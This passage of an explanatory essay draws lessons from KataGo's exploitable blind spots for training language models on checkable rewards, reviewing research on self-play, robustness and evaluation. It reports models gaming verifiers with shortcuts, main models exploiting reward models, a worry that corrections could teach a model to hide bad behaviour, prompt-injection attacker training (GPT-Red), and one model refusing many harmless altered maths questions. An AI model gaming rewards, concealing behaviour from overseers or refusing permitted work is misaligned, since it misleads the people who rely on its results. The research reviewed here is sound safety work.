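where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this change, learning provably settles at a single point. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. The sequence of these points converges to an equilibrium of the original game, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. The proof covers exact calculations, while DeepNash approximates them with a deep network and then filters out unlikely moves and obvious mistakes.

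Perolat and colleagues could not check how exploitable DeepNash was, because finding a best response in Stratego takes too much computation. They report instead that it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players and more than 97% of its games against existing programs. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was at least as impressive before 2022. In the five games that Rudolph and colleagues tested, DeepNash's learning method sometimes matched the policy-gradient methods but usually did worse.

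Work from 2025 and 2026 has made self-play possible with much less computation but has added little evidence about exploitability in large games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduces Ataraxos, which combines self-play with search and beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained by plain self-play with only a win/loss reward. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest humans at the strategy game Generals.io by 189–67 and 32–18. These results measure ordinary strength, on which KataGo would also have done well.

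*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite the code of PSRO and of a standard poker algorithm, scoring each version by its exploitability on a set of test games. This works only in games where a computer can calculate exploitability, so it can't directly show whether an improved algorithm would protect a Go engine.

Other methods vary the situations as well as the opponents, which addresses coverage more directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which keeps a population of opponents and stores, for each one, starting situations in which the learner falls well short of what it could achieve. It then trains the learner on the pairs of opponent and situation with the largest shortfall. The tests used a laser-tag game and car racing. In Go, such a method might find ring positions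 without a person choosing them, but only if its estimate of the shortfall didn't come from a value head that misjudges those positions.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full-sized Go engine trained with PSRO, a league or DeepNash's method. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. recommend such approaches only as future work. *JiangJun* (2023) tackles circular dominance in Xiangqi (Chinese chess), a full-sized board game without Go's ring-shaped groups.

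The closest experiment in Go is the nine rounds of attack and defence. PSRO would have trained each victim against a weighted mix of all earlier agents, instead of the latest adversary and itself. That might not have changed much, because the victims struggled mainly with new rings, not old adversaries. PSRO would also have to find those rings before it could train against them, and each new adversary could again take hundreds of GPU-days.

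## What does the Go result imply for other training with checkable rewards?

Language models now also learn from rewards that a program computes, much as a program scores a finished game of Go. For example, the program might compare the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run tests on code the model wrote. This is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described it as the major new stage of language-model training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

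### How the reward works

Before this stage, the model has already learned to predict a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. It then attempts problems, and a program checks its final answers. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, define a reward equivalent to

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

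where $a$ is the model's final answer and $a^*$ is the correct one. The reasoning that the model writes before its answer has no effect on the reward.

In a widely used method called GRPO, the model makes $N$ attempts at the same problem. The simplest version compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_j$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

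Go is a precedent for training with checkable rewards, because AlphaZero became very strong without human ratings of its moves. Google DeepMind (2026) calls AlphaProof, its theorem-proving program, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Nature Asia (2025) reports that it performed at silver-medal level on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

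### What training rarely sees

A correct reward avoids human grading errors, but it only scores what the model does in training. KataGo's reward was correct in every self-play game, but too few of those games contained large rings of stones for it to learn to handle them.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in small language models. They trained the models from scratch on written records of nine million puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams. In a few games the lock has changed, and only a second tool works. After the key fails twice, the second tool is the better choice. The team varied how often the records showed a player switching tools at that point, then trained the models further with a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle in time.

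Nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch when the records contained the switch in one of every 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs learned it when the records contained it in at most one of every 232. Training instead made the switch rarer, because the key kept earning rewards.

Whether a run succeeded depended mainly on how many groups could be expected to contain at least one successful switch. If every attempt has the same chance $q$ of switching and winning, then $M$ groups of $N$ attempts should contain

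$$M\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]$$

such groups. With about 35 of them, half of the runs learned the switch. With 10, about one run in ten did, and with 80, about nine in ten. Suppose an attempt succeeds this way once in a thousand tries, and groups have eight attempts. Reaching 35 would take about 4,400 groups, or about 44,000 if the success were ten times rarer.

The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and this training method, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. But the count predicted the outcomes well across 400 runs. It also predicted that more training would help with the switch no run had learned, and 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times as much.

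When a puzzle model learned to switch, it nearly always did so for all nine tested rules. In one run, the model switched even on a rule for which it had never tried the second tool during this training. KataGo, by contrast, learned to handle the rings in its training but still lost to rings of other shapes. The puzzle rules all share one simple pattern, which probably made it easier for the models to apply what they learned from one rule to the others.

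A model can also succeed too often to learn. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) considers problems that a model solves about 95% of the time. A group of eight attempts then contains no failure about two-thirds of the time, so the model learns nothing from most groups. The paper proposes starting new attempts from the opening part of a rare wrong solution, so that the model practises recovering. David Wu took a similar approach to repairing KataGo, starting games with a ring already on the board.

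Theoretical guarantees don't remove the need to test models in new situations. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves a limit on how far a model's true average reward on a new kind of problem can differ from its measured reward. The proof assumes access to a sample of the new problems and a program that can score the model's answers to them. The guarantee also covers only the average, so an attacker can still look for individual problems where the model fails.

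### Is Go an easy case or a hard one?

In some ways, Go should favour robustness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, explains that the researchers chose Go because they expected its engines to be unusually hard to exploit. The game is zero-sum and an attacker is limited to legal moves, whereas someone attacking a language model can write almost anything. If Go engines still have exploitable gaps, language models are likely to have them too.

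Language-model rewards are also often less exact than a Go score. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested models on logic tasks with a checker that could reward shortcuts. The models took shortcuts mostly on the harder tasks, and smaller models took many more than GPT-5 did. One open model, Olmo 3.1, began taking shortcuts after longer training on checkable rewards. This problem comes from a wrong reward rather than a shortage of examples.

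A checker can also reward bad reasoning when the final answer is correct. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes reached correct answers through flawed reasoning that is unlikely to work on other problems. The models' reasoning improved little during training on the examples they failed to learn properly. Similarly, in self-play, an engine can misjudge a ring and still win because its opponent makes the same mistake.

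In other ways, Go is a harder case than language. KataGo started from random parameters and played almost entirely against itself, so it had little other knowledge to use when a position was unlike its training games. A language model is first trained on text about many subjects, including explanations of methods it may never need during its later training. Checkable rewards can then bring out abilities the model already has.

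*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides some evidence of this. The researchers took a four-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained on text but not trained further, and trained it with checkable rewards on maths problems alone. Its score rose from 58.5 to 82.9 on HumanEval, a coding test, and from 26.5 to 64.2 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests. Its score on a set of difficult science questions stayed at 43.4. When the researchers instead taught the model to imitate 5,000 worked maths solutions, its coding score rose only to 62.2 and its science score fell to 10.1.

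A language model that gets better at coding after training on maths problems probably could already code. Part of the gain may come from learning to give complete answers in a usable form. An untrained Go network, by contrast, has no existing abilities for training to bring out. The Go result is therefore good evidence that a correct reward is not enough for robustness, but we can infer little from it about how often a language model will fail.

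### When a program checks every output

The damage from a blind spot also depends on how people use the system. AlphaProof writes its proofs in a formal language, so a program can check every step. If the model is bad at some kind of problem, its proofs fail the check and it tries again. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, it needs 100 attempts on average. If its chance is zero, it never finds a valid proof, but the program still rejects the invalid ones.

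A Go engine has no such protection. During a game, a program can check that a move is legal but not that it preserves a winning position. The engine also can't take back a bad move.

Checking outputs protects only against the errors the check covers. A valid formal proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one a mathematician intended. Code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. If an AI agent sends a message or deletes a file by mistake, the action can't always be undone when a later check finds the error, so an agent that acts before its outputs are checked is in much the same position as a Go engine.

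### Models that grade other models

For many tasks, no program can score the output. In those cases, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings, and train the main model to get high scores from it. This is one common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Adam Gleave, who worked on the attacks on KataGo, argues that the reward model is likely to have weaknesses of its own. The main model is then in the same position as the Go adversary, because it trains against another network and is rewarded for that network's mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates this risk as high for training on human feedback and for methods in which AI systems help people oversee stronger ones. It rates it as low to medium for imitating examples, because that training doesn't reward the model for fooling a grader. These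 ratings are subjective, as is the essay's 35% chance that nobody ever makes AI systems robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploits.

In online discussions in 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Gleave that in ordinary training on human feedback, weak reward models mainly make training need more data. When the main model finds a mistake in the reward model, human raters mark down the resulting outputs, and developers then update the reward model. The reward model only has to be right about the kind of output that the main model currently produces. Developers also usually penalise the main model for moving far from its starting point, which limits how much it can exploit the reward model. Greenblatt thought the amount of data needed was already manageable and was falling as models improved.

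Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary feedback training. He thought that, at worst, the main model would move from one exploit to the next and be useless, but probably not very dangerous. He was less sure that the extra data would stay practical to collect. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, the number of ratings needed could grow exponentially. He also pointed out that adversarial training with practical amounts of compute had left other systems vulnerable, and he saw no reason for human feedback to do better.

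Gleave's other objection was about tasks too complex for people to judge. Greenblatt thought that a similar argument would cover methods in which AI systems help with the judging. Gleave replied that people can't correct a reward model if they can't recognise its mistakes. He also worried that if a model had learned bad behaviour from a faulty reward, later corrections might teach it to hide that behaviour.

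The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go support parts of both arguments. Each defence needed little compute to learn to stop its current attacker, as Greenblatt's account suggests. But the final engine still lost many games to the next adversary, which supports Gleave's doubts about correcting exploits one at a time. Go is a harsher test than ordinary feedback training, though, because an engine has to withstand any opponent, while a reward model only has to grade one main model at a time. Gleave's objection about tasks that people can't judge is stronger, because Greenblatt's reply relies on human corrections.

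### Is the Go flaw only a curiosity?

One participant in the 2023 discussions called the Go attack a curiosity at best, saying that its cause was probably known and that new training would almost certainly fix it. Another replied that people might find no further flaws in Go engines simply because few would look. He asked those who expected training to solve the problem to predict which systems would stop having such weaknesses, and when.

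More training has not yet fixed the flaw in published tests, and the gift attack showed that cyclic groups were not the only weakness. But people who only use KataGo to study ordinary games can reasonably treat the flaw as a curiosity.

Gleave recalls that, before the result, around half of the people who gave him an opinion thought he was very unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half thought it obviously existed and there was no point in demonstrating it. Gleave himself expected weaknesses but didn't know how hard they would be to find. Afterwards, he expected making systems larger to improve their robustness less than he had previously thought.

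### Training language models against an attacker

A prompt injection is text that a stranger plants in a web page or email to make an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI used self-play to protect its models from these attacks. An attacking model and a defending model both keep learning as they compete. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing its original task. The attacker can change only a limited piece of untrusted content, but it can test drafts on the defender first.

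In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as each Go adversary settled on one kind of ring. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, which encouraged the attacker to look for weaknesses specific to each. Training the resulting attacker, GPT-Red, took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the model could also resist attacks unlike those it had trained on, OpenAI excluded the strongest attacks, several sets of tasks and all agentic coding from the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every one of these tests, and 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red created new attacks on a separate set of tasks, fewer than 4% succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 competition.

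These results show that the training protects against more than the attacks it included. They don't show whether a new attacker would succeed, because GPT-Red had trained against earlier models, not the finished GPT-5.6. In Go, the repaired engines also beat the old adversaries, but they lost when researchers trained those adversaries further. Wallace and colleagues plan to keep training stronger attackers and describe robustness as "far from solved".

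Li and colleagues used self-play to address a different weakness. Models that solve a maths problem easily can fail if someone inserts a mistake into their partly written solution. They had one model play two roles. As the polluter, it rewrites a short part of a correct solution to include a plausible error, and earns a reward if the solver then fails. As the solver, it continues from the altered text and earns a reward for the right answer.

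At first the solver almost never recovered, so most groups of attempts contained no success to learn from. The team therefore showed the solver the correct and altered versions side by side and had it write a correction, then trained it to produce that correction when given only the altered version.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after GPT-5 inserted the errors. GPT-5 had not acted as the polluter in training. The test used only problems that the models reliably solved without the errors.

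| Model | Before training | Self-play without guidance | Self-play with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 95.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 98.7% |

Training against an opponent helped only moderately on its own. The models improved much more once successful recoveries were common enough to learn from. Qwen3-8B's score on ordinary problems also rose, from 84.9% to 93.7%. The training carried over to errors written by a different model, GPT-5, but GPT-5 had not practised against the finished solvers.

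### Does more reasoning help?

Language models can also spend more computation on reasoning before they answer, which is loosely comparable to a deeper search in Go. Earlier work found that this makes large proprietary models more robust. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models when attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

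*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust. It argues that this is because a model can use the computation better when the parts of an attack resemble its training data. KataGo partly fits this pattern, since extra search helped it much less against the cyclic attack than against the pass attack.

### Unfamiliar versions of a task

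Models trained on checkable rewards may also struggle when nobody is attacking them. One simple test is to give them problems newer than their training data. *EternalMath* (2026) does this with problems from recent mathematical research and finds that models do only negligibly worse on them than on older problems. That is good evidence against simple memorisation, but the new problems may still resemble ones in the training data.

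Training on one kind of task doesn't always help with another. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained models that work with both images and text on visual puzzles such as jigsaws and rotated pictures. Training on one type of puzzle improved performance on that type but made the models worse at others than before. Training on a mix of puzzles reduced this problem. Maths training, by contrast, did improve coding, so transfer seems to depend heavily on the tasks and on what the model has already learned.

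In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and altered the text in 13 ways without changing the problems. For example, they reversed the letters in each word or wound the text through a grid. They told the models how to undo each change, which a person could do with pen and paper.

On the altered questions, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of them. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 questions when the text wound back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it wound up and down the columns.

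Some of the lost accuracy may have little to do with mathematics, because the models had to decode each question before solving it and the team counted any answer that reached the length limit as wrong. Still, GPT-5.4 and Gemini lost little accuracy, which shows that strong models can cope with many unfamiliar formats. The team chose the 13 changes in advance, so the test doesn't measure how these models would do on the worst possible format. In Go, too, tests with scripted strategies gave little indication of what a trained adversary could do.
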